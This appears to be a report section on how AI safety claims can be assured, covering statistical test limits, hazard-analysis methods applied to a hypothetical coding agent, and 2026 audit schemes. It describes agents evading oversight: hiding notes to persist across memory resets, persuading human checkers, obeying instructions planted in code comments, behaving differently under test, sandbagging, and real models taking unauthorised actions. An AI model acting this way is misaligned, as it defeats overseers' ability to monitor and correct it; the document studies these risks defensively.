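The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s shows how difficult it is to turn process evidence into a number, even with an established technology. The reactor's main protection system used software, and the original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree on whether the development process, tests and code analysis supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly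 because a simpler backup system without software could be relied on for more of the protection. The backup allowed the regulators to accept this weaker claim and approve the plant without settling the argument about the original figure. Extensive tests after licensing supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

### How unknown hazards break the calculation

A fault is a departure from some requirement. Butler and Finelli observe that software is correct or incorrect only "with respect to its specification", and Strigini and Povyakalo define the relevant faults as those that violate the safety requirements. If the requirements omit a hazard, a system with no faults by this definition can still kill someone. Something similar happened on the launch pad with the Mercury capsule's parachute equipment, which responded as designed to a situation its designers had not considered.

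A hazard missing from the list also affects the test results. Whoever or whatever judges the trials will usually check for the failures on the list, so a trial that caused an unlisted harm may be counted as failure-free. The omission can make both the process evidence and the test evidence look better than they should, so agreement between them doesn't protect against a missing hazard.

Even with familiar hazards, the failure rate that a developer multiplies by its expected number of users depends heavily on what it counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper, collected 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts and counted failures in three ways. The narrowest definition covered only harmful answers, the next added failures to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish about 6% of the time.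 Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse about 14% of the time.

The calculation is also invalid if the trials do not resemble later use. Fialuridine's harm appeared only in the thirteenth week of treatment, so repeating the earlier four-week study with 1,000 patients would have greatly lowered the statistical bound without making anyone safer.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express the total risk as

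P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

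An allowance of 1 in 1,000 for error is not excessive. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Some flawed papers are never retracted, but a flaw that merits retraction may not change a risk estimate much. They also cite hospital studies that imply errors in about 1–2% of drug doses, even though a simple arithmetic mistake in a dose can kill.

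Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, but they also examine earlier arguments about collider safety. One fear was that a collider might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An analysis for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction.

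After correcting the flaw, however, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and the formula doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues accept is the hardest term to estimate. The formula is therefore better for showing that a tiny risk estimate deserves little trust than for replacing it.

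Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than calculated. This is true for moderate risks, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the doubt can never be removed. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, and that some remaining doubt can be acceptable. This reply helps less when process evidence and tests rely on the same hazard list, because they are not independent.

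Suppose there is a 5% chance that the requirements or tests missed something important, and that the model would then fail once in 100 uses. With these invented figures, the formula adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, to Larkfield's bound of 4 in 100,000. The added risk is about 12 times the original bound. A million clean trials instead of 1,000 would reduce the bound to 4 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 5 in 10,000, so Larkfield would learn more by looking for what the tests had missed than by running more of them.

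### Applying the numbers to AI

Language models clearly have faults that cause many ordinary failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly and found failures in every model tested. They occurred about 5.5% of the time even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. For these failures p is zero, and no audit of the developer could raise it. A positive p is more plausible for a dangerous task that a model may be unable to do, such as designing a new weapon. But the developer would need evidence that the model can't do it, and a more capable model could.

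Some narrower abilities are much more reliable. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports no failures in 100,000 runs for some combinations of model and task, when the system took a majority vote over eight answers. If the runs were independent and representative, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. "Five nines" means at most one failure in 100,000, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

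Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to tests in which people try to make a model behave harmfully. Kaur argues that critics who dismiss such tests go too far, because AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to show a failure rate below 1%. A run with no failures multiplies the odds that the model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1% by about 14. It multiplies the odds of a 0.05% rate rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. For a harm much rarer than one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not double the odds in favour of a rate half as high.

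A more skilful search can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed attack is nine times as likely if the model is safe. It would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% as strongly. If the team succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a failed attack would not be evidence either way. This comparison is useful for tests of known hazards, but nobody can measure how often a test detects a hazard that no one has encountered.

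Kaur also considers a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. If a single decision to do so governs all its answers, thousands of trials are not independent, and running more will not show how the model behaves outside the test.

Developers may report too little for outsiders to do even the basic calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares published results of zero or nearly zero from several companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Google's allowed 5 to 30, depending on difficulty. Outsiders can't simply use any of these counts as n in the rule of three. A reported 0% is even less informative without a number of trials or a rounding rule. The comparison used one early document per developer, so it does not show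 how common the problem is.

The number of attempts after release matters too. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that split a dangerous task into stages and start an AI agent at each one. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten tests at each. If every failure after release sends the agent back to the start, these 40 results can support, with 97.5% confidence, a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts.

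Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a stage in real use than in the test, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The tests do not check this. The calculation could be invalid if the agent learned from its failures, received help from a user or found a route that skipped a stage.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper, predicts failures in models that may receive far more queries from users than they did from testers. Its method measures the small probability that each test query would cause a failure, then uses the pattern in these probabilities to forecast the highest ones after release. This gets more information from each test than recording only a pass or fail. But researchers must first choose a behaviour to measure, so the forecast covers only hazards they have thought of.

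Other researchers have tried to put a number on a whole safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to be true. To have 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They doubted that developers could justify such high confidence, especially for predictions about the future, but found that trying to assign numbers helped improve the argument.

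Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts to make the estimates easier to reproduce. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, particularly if all the models learned from the same literature and overlook the same hazard. Barrett and colleagues also recommend asking outsiders to look for flaws in the safety case, which seems more likely to uncover a missing component than asking the panel for more precise probabilities.

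Littlewood and Strigini describe respected safety engineers who consider probabilities for design faults a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people who disagree about which practices make a system safe are already disagreeing about how often it will cause accidents, and that a calculation can show how little evidence there is. Their reply is a good defence of using numbers to reject an overconfident claim, but a much weaker reason to approve a first-of-a-kind system because its calculated probability of failure is low.

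## Can a procedure find hazards that nobody has listed?

When the main doubt is whether the tests covered the right hazards, the developer has to search for hazards the tests missed. The strongest reply to the sceptics is that a standard can require this search, and an auditor can check how well engineers did it without knowing which hazards there were to find.

Suppose Larkfield gives its engineers an AI agent that can read and change the company's code. An engineer sets a task, the agent edits the code and runs tests, and a colleague approves the change before it takes effect. After each session, a monitoring program reads the log and reports anything suspicious to the security team, which can stop the agent.

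### Searching with guide words

Engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for chemical plants in the early 1960s. People from several disciplines meet under an independent leader and go through a design one step at a time. They apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "early" to each step to suggest how it could depart from the designers' intention. For each departure, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing protection, then assigns someone to deal with any gap.

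The table applies five guide words to one step at Larkfield, in which a colleague reviews the agent's change.

| Guide word | Departure from the intended step | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The change takes effect without a review | Nobody notices a harmful change |
| More | The agent submits hundreds of changes a day | The colleague approves them without reading closely |
| As well as | The agent has altered the tests as well as the code | A faulty change passes its tests |
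| Other than | The agent's description does not match the code | The colleague approves something they did not intend to |
| Early | The colleague approves the change before the monitoring program reports | The warning arrives too late |

The team doesn't need an accident record to get this far. But guide words only prompt questions. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues warn in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a team can consider the right departure and still fail to recognise its cause or consequence. They think the completeness of a study depends critically on the skill of the leader and team.

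HAZOP is also poor at finding harm that arises when a system works as intended. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) explain in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* that HAZOP treats accidents as departures from the design and assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. At Larkfield, the reviewer is meant to read the agent's explanation along with the code. A convincing explanation could make the reviewer less likely to notice a flaw, even when everyone follows the design.

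That example comes from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues' *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which analyses the use of coding agents inside AI companies. They decided against HAZOP because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose and does not allow for an adversary, which an agent might become if it tried to get around its safeguards.

### Starting from the losses

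System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson's handbook, starts from the outcomes people want to prevent. Larkfield's analysts would first list losses, such as losing control of the company's code, and the conditions that could lead to them. One such condition is an agent too capable for its safeguards.

Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The security team can stop the agent, the engineer gives it tasks, and the agent changes the code. Logs, alerts and test results carry information back in the other direction. The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA provides four standard categories, which might produce these answers for the security team's command to stop the agent:

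| Category | Unsafe version of the stop command |
|---|---|
| Not given | The team leaves the agent running while it copies secret files |
| Given, and causes harm | The team stops the agent halfway through an urgent repair |
| Wrong time or order | The team stops the agent after a harmful change has taken effect |
| Wrong duration | The team restarts the agent before anyone understands what it did |

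Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. Carlucci and colleagues give two reasons a security team might stop an agent too late. The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval under a slow internal procedure, or the alert may still be in a queue. No component has failed in either case, so failure mode and effects analysis, the part-by-part method that NASA used, could easily miss both.

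Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and modelled a typical AI company, so they identified possible weaknesses, not faults at a particular developer. Some are specific enough for an auditor to investigate. For example, they found that the published rules name someone who can extend an agent's use but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. They also considered how ordinary changes in people's work could combine to cause harm. When a company upgrades the model, for instance, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring remains tuned to the old model.

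### What STPA added to an existing threat list

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on a similar agent, which ran experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this situation, with safeguards that included a less capable AI monitor, a human who checked suspicious work, and regular resets of the agent's memory.

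Mylius started with a list of 18 hazards from a threat model and concentrated on one, the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. The analysis then followed four unsafe control actions back to possible causes:

- Staff detect a leak but delay the shutdown because managers want to finish a research project, and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- A software bug makes the memory reset fail, and nothing confirms whether the reset worked.
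- The agent persuades the human checker that a suspicious piece of work is trustworthy.
- The agent hides notes in files it may legitimately edit, and so carries information from one task to the next despite the resets.

These causes are partly technical and partly human or organisational. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured discussion may miss, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case.

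The result is encouraging but modest. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it was easy to improve. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Most importantly, the sketch already listed data leaks. The analysis usefully found more ways they could happen, but it did not test whether STPA could find a danger that nobody had thought of.

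Mylius also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers spent five months applying STPA part-time to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is closer to what a developer needs to know because the incidents were real, although Google judged in hindsight whether they could have been prevented.

### Scenarios that are unknown and unsafe

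Makers of automated cars have a similar problem, because a camera can work as specified and still mistake a reflection for another vehicle. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the original feature of this approach is that it explicitly addresses scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

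Under the standard, engineers search for design weaknesses and for conditions that could trigger them. After testing, they must show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. They must also monitor vehicles on the road, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

Although the standard does not cover coding agents, Larkfield could use this approach. It could run its agent on a random sample of real tasks in an isolated copy of the code and investigate every unexpected result. If the agent obeyed an instruction that another agent had left in a comment, engineers would add this scenario to the known ones, fix the weakness and test similar cases. They would continue sampling until new scenarios became rare enough.

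Deciding what is rare enough is difficult. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no figures, such as the number of hazardous scenarios or how often they occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are many rare triggers, finding enough of them may cost too much, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

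Suppose 1,000 different triggers each make the agent fail once in a million tasks. Together they cause one failure in every 1,000 tasks, but fixing one trigger removes only a thousandth of the risk. Halving the risk would take about 690,000 tasks, even if engineers noticed every failure and fixed its trigger perfectly.

### Testing without a script

In open-ended adversarial testing, people or other AI systems try to make the agent cause harm, choosing their attacks as they go instead of following a fixed set. Larkfield might give a tester a copy of its systems and ask them to spend a week trying to get the agent to do anything its users would object to. When something odd happens, the tester changes one condition at a time to find the cause. Colleagues then try to reproduce the result and look for related weaknesses.

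Testing the agent can reveal hazards that a review on paper would miss, because the agent may do something that isn't in anyone's diagram. But the tester still has to provoke the behaviour and recognise that it matters. A short test is particularly likely to miss problems that develop over many hours or involve several connected systems.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using its Mythos Preview model more widely as an agent inside the company. The review did not reveal the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only later, through continued monitoring of the model's internal use.

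### Tracking anomalies and near misses

Larkfield therefore needs a routine for investigating odd behaviour in everyday use, even when it does no harm. Suppose the agent tries to open a payroll file that it doesn't need, and the permission system blocks it. An engineer records the attempt, and someone outside the agent's team looks for the cause. Staff then search old logs for similar attempts. If they find a new hazard, they add it to the hazard list, change the safeguards and check that the change works.

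Records of anomalies are useless if nobody acts on them. NASA had reports of damaged O-rings and foam strikes, but its managers came to accept both. Carlucci and colleagues describe how monitoring at an AI company could weaken in a similar way. Staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, grant more exceptions to the rules and give reviewers more changes to read. Each decision seems reasonable, but together they make the next anomaly harder to notice.

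Anomaly tracking can reveal a hazard that no analyst imagined, but only after the hazard has appeared, so relying on it is safe only when the first appearance is likely to be mild. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses three incidents in which OpenAI or Anthropic models took unauthorised actions beyond their boundaries. The models acted against real systems, so outsiders bore some of the risk of discovering what the models could do.

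### How much do searches miss?

Few studies compare the problems predicted in a hazard search with those that later occurred. None of the comparisons below involves an advanced AI system, but they show how much people can miss in ordinary settings.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams from English teaching hospitals that each used failure mode and effects analysis to examine how staff gave patients two antibiotics. The researchers compared the results with 22 incidents staff had reported. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 cases (59%). Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem.

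A missed dose is a familiar hazard. The reports dated from before the teams met, so an auditor could have found the gap by comparing the teams' lists with the hospitals' files. Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff do not report everything. Still, people who overlook such a hazard are unlikely to find every hazard in a system that is new to everyone.

*Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), which summarises an earlier paper about the same exercise, reports that the teams also disagreed with each other. Each team listed about 50 ways the process could fail, but only 17 were on both lists, and the teams did not agree on the five most important.

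Better-prepared teams may agree more. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports that when two equally expert teams carried out HAZOPs of the same industrial unit, their findings overlapped by 80%. However, the Institute was reporting on its own experiments, and the teams were examining established industrial plant.

Changing the method, like changing the team, can find different hazards. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares the two methods on a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. Only 13 were common to both, so together they found 30. The study used each method once, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the people using them.

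Heikkilä and colleagues found less difference when separate teams applied HAZOP and STPA to driverless vehicles that move shipping containers. The two methods identified mostly similar scenarios, partly because their prompts about timing and order are alike. The teams had also exchanged some ideas at the beginning. Teikari reported in a 2014 review that, in some systems, STPA had found faults that older methods had missed. These studies support using more than one method, but they do not show that STPA is reliably more complete.

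The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting how many marked fish appear in the next.

estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) / found by both

For the braking system, this gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards. The two methods found 30, so around six may be missing. For the hospital teams, it gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 hazards. Their combined lists contained about 83, so more than 60 may be missing.

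The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams with the same blind spots would produce identical lists, and the estimated number of missed hazards would be zero. The consultancy's 80% overlap could therefore mean that its teams were thorough, that they thought alike, or both.

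### Why every search depends on a model of the system

Analysts can only examine the system as they understand it. If Larkfield's diagram has no line between two agents, nobody using STPA will ask what happens when they communicate through comments in the code. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) makes the related point that traditional hazard analysis considers only the risks inside a boundary people have drawn in advance.

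DNV's *Reductionism vs Systems approach* compares the search for hazards to looking for needles in a haystack. Experienced engineers look where they have found hazards before, which is a disadvantage when the technology is new. DNV prefers to model the whole system from several angles, including its parts, surroundings, relationships and processes. This should lead analysts to look in places that experience would not suggest, but DNV accepts that they may still miss some hazards.

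The result also depends on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues say that other people using the same sources would plausibly have drawn different diagrams and found different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, whose advantage is that they let an auditor see each judgement. The auditor can then challenge those judgements, but still needs to know enough about AI agents to notice what the diagram leaves out.

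### Estimating the chance of another surprise

Testers can use the pattern in their findings to estimate how often the next one will be new. The method is called the Good-Turing estimate. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and it needs no advance knowledge of how many types exist. In its simplest form:

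chance that the next finding is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / total findings

Suppose Larkfield's testers have recorded 200 problems with the agent and sorted them into types, and 12 of those types have appeared exactly once. The estimate is then 12 / 200, or 6%.

This works because each of the 200 findings can be compared with the other 199. For 12 of them, no other finding is of the same type, so those 12 would have been new. If the next finding comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it should be new about as often.

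The 6% is the chance per problem found, not per attempt. If the testers needed 10,000 attempts to find the 200 problems, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type of problem is about 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%.

The estimate can also help when testers have found no failures. They can sort all the agent's behaviour into types, harmful or not. The first failure would be a new type of behaviour, so the chance of seeing any new type is an approximate upper limit on the chance of a failure. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this use for ordinary software. Testers must sort behaviour finely enough that a failure would not be assigned to the same type as harmless behaviour.

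The estimate fails when the agent's capabilities change. Suppose Larkfield installs a stronger model, and a fifth of the problems it causes are ones the old model could not cause, such as hiding notes to use after a memory reset. The first finding then has at least a 20% chance of being new, rather than the estimated 6%. The 200 earlier findings could not have shown this because they could not have included these problems.

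Larkfield would have to start a new count. If the first five findings with the new model were all of different types, the estimate would be 5 / 5, or 100%. That figure is imprecise, but it reflects the company's knowledge more accurately than the reassuring 6% from the old model.

The estimate can be misleading even if the model stays the same. If one tester finds a successful trick and ten others copy it, the total number of findings rises but the number of types seen once does not, so the estimate falls even though nobody has searched anywhere new. Sorting findings into broader categories also lowers the estimate. Nor does it measure how serious the next new type will be. A 6% chance of a new kind of harmless formatting error matters much less than a 6% chance of a new way to leak the company's code.

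### What an auditor can check

A short list of hazards may come from a safe system or a weak search. To tell which, an auditor needs to know what the searchers considered as well as what they found. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that some recorded only the HAZOP results that required action, while others made an entry for every guide word, even if the team found no hazard. From the shorter records, an auditor cannot tell whether a team considered a deviation and dismissed it or never considered it. Fuller records make an audit possible, but Rushton and colleagues caution that they do not prove the study was effective.

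Independence matters because people who want to release a system may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes the safety case for a Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. The official review concluded that the document "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Hawkins recommends that, while still building the argument, developers look for reasons each claim might be false, and that they then obtain an independent review. At Larkfield, an auditor could find out who chose the searchers, whether the searchers could investigate anything, and whether the agent's team could edit their report.

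The auditor can check diversity by finding out what the searchers knew and how they worked. Two groups that list hazards separately and then compare their lists are likely to cover more than a single large meeting would. A security engineer, a daily user of the agent and an accident investigator from another industry would probably ask different questions, while five people from the team that built the agent might ask similar ones.

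Testing time is easy to measure, but a thousand hours of one-day tests may reveal nothing about an agent that causes trouble only after a week. The auditor should compare the length of each test with the length of the work the agent will do. Carlucci and colleagues suggest four checks after release: how much of the agent's activity the company monitors, how long staff take to respond to an alert, how many changes each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. They would give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of it could help an attacker.

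The auditor can also choose several surprises from the search and trace them through the company's records to see how the company responded. A good response might be a redesigned safeguard, a new test or a delayed release. If the same surprise keeps recurring, or managers repeatedly relabel surprises as acceptable, the search is not protecting anyone.

If the search team reports no surprises, the auditor could plant ten flaws in a test copy of the system and ask the team to search again. Finding nine would show that the team can find the kinds of flaw an auditor thinks of, which may not include the one that matters. If the team finds only three, Larkfield has little reason to trust its first report.

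## What do audits of AI developers check in 2026, and what do they say about unlisted hazards?

An auditor can judge a search for unlisted hazards only if the audit's terms cover it. Most rules and proposals for auditing AI developers start from a list of hazards and deal with what the company is doing about each one. They differ in how much an outsider gets to see and in whether anyone has to look for hazards not on the list.

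### The main schemes and their hazard lists

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues proposed an internal audit team that reports to the company's board. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that independent organisations audit the most advanced developers. Companies can already hire a certification body to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Developers can also voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies have written their own frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025).

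| Scheme | Hazard list | What someone checks | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, social harms such as addiction to AI | The company's safety claims, systems and practices | Model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, with more access at higher levels of assurance |
| Gomez and colleagues | The risks in an audit plan that the board approves | Controls on the model, on the systems around it and on governance | Anything from organisation charts to logs and code |
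| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whatever the company's own risk assessment identifies | The management system | Documents, interviews and sampled records |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks, plus others the developer must identify | The developer assesses itself, and outside evaluators test the model | Enough to test the model properly |
| California SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, a model evading control | No compulsory audit | Up to the developer |
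| OpenAI's framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Whether a model has reached a danger threshold and has adequate safeguards | Up to OpenAI |

Illinois has gone further than California. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute. They also quote the companies' own frameworks, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise to use outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises to use them "when available and feasible". These promises are so loosely worded that an auditor would struggle to find a company in breach of them.

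### Duties to look beyond the list

The EU Code has the clearest requirement to look for hazards beyond those it names. Developers that sign it must assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also list other large-scale dangers to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and run some open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

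If Larkfield signed the Code, an auditor could ask for the longer list, see which dangers the company had considered and dropped, and find out who made each decision. The list would be like the fuller HAZOP records, which include the deviations a team dismissed. But a company can write a long list without thinking hard about any entry, so the auditor would still have to judge the quality of the reasoning.

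Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, points out that the Code also requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, because their assessments are limited and uncertain. NASA's allowance for missed risk is similar, except that NASA had a record of accidents from which to estimate its size.

Under California's SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable", so a developer can leave out a danger that nobody could have expected and still comply, as it can under the assurance standard ISAE 3000. The law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and by protecting employees who report serious dangers. These provisions can apply to a hazard nobody foresaw, but only after someone has noticed it.

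OpenAI's framework sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure them. Measurable thresholds make an audit easier. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI judged that neither of two new models had reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement, and gave them the same safeguards as an earlier model. An auditor could check the tests behind that decision. But OpenAI cannot set a threshold for a danger nobody has thought of, because nobody can measure it. The framework puts less well-understood dangers in a second group, the research categories, which have no thresholds. These include "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, and attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards.

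Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company identifies its own risks. An annex suggests sources of risk to consider, including immature technology. The auditor confirms that the company has a way of assessing risks, uses it and corrects failures. As with ISO 9001, the certificate applies to the management system, not to any particular model. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues noted that developers published security certificates and the results of outside model tests, but found little evidence that anyone was assuring company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

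Brundage and colleagues use four categories broad enough to cover almost any harm. An auditor can therefore justify looking into something unusual, but the categories give little idea of where to start. The recommendations on method are more useful for finding unlisted hazards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures instead of validating the company's, and that they be free to change the scope as issues emerge. They also recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

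Their proposal also defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system. At level 2, which they recommend as the next goal for leading developers, auditors see more and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

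The safety case in the lift example had four premises. A higher level of assurance mainly strengthens the premise that the maker carried out the steps. It does less to support the premise that the hazard list is complete, because an honest company can still overlook a hazard. Wider access does, however, give auditors more chances to find such a hazard.

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and become outdated fastest, partly because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits, which cover matters such as who can block a release and how staff raise concerns, cost the least and stay valid the longest. But a finding about the board can remain valid after the model changes because it contains so little information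 about the model.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Until 2026, outside assessors mostly tested a model through an external interface before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such tests as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered the field young and noted that few organisations could do the work.

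Some assessors also reviewed companies' own risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for an early review of an Anthropic report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from METR's previous review. Reviewers can test an argument this way, but they are unlikely to learn about a problem that nobody at the company has written down or thought to mention.

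METR examined the systems more directly for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that in March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that an outsider can find something new by working inside a company, although weak monitoring is a familiar kind of problem.

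In September, after the attack on Hugging Face described below, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access comparable to an employee's (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants legislation to cover both embedded evaluators and audits.

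Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and with the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent and hold no equity in the company, but acknowledges that the industry has no settled way to fund them. A joint investment of this size could make Accenture's independence harder to demonstrate.

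OpenAI chose four assessors, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table summarises their work.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Product |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Product |
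| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later the monitoring system | Product, including tests of safeguards |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Process, supported by some tests of its own |

Most of this is product assurance. Transluce comes closest to a process audit because it will review OpenAI's safety case documents and how well OpenAI tests its models. None of the four focuses mainly on the company's governance.

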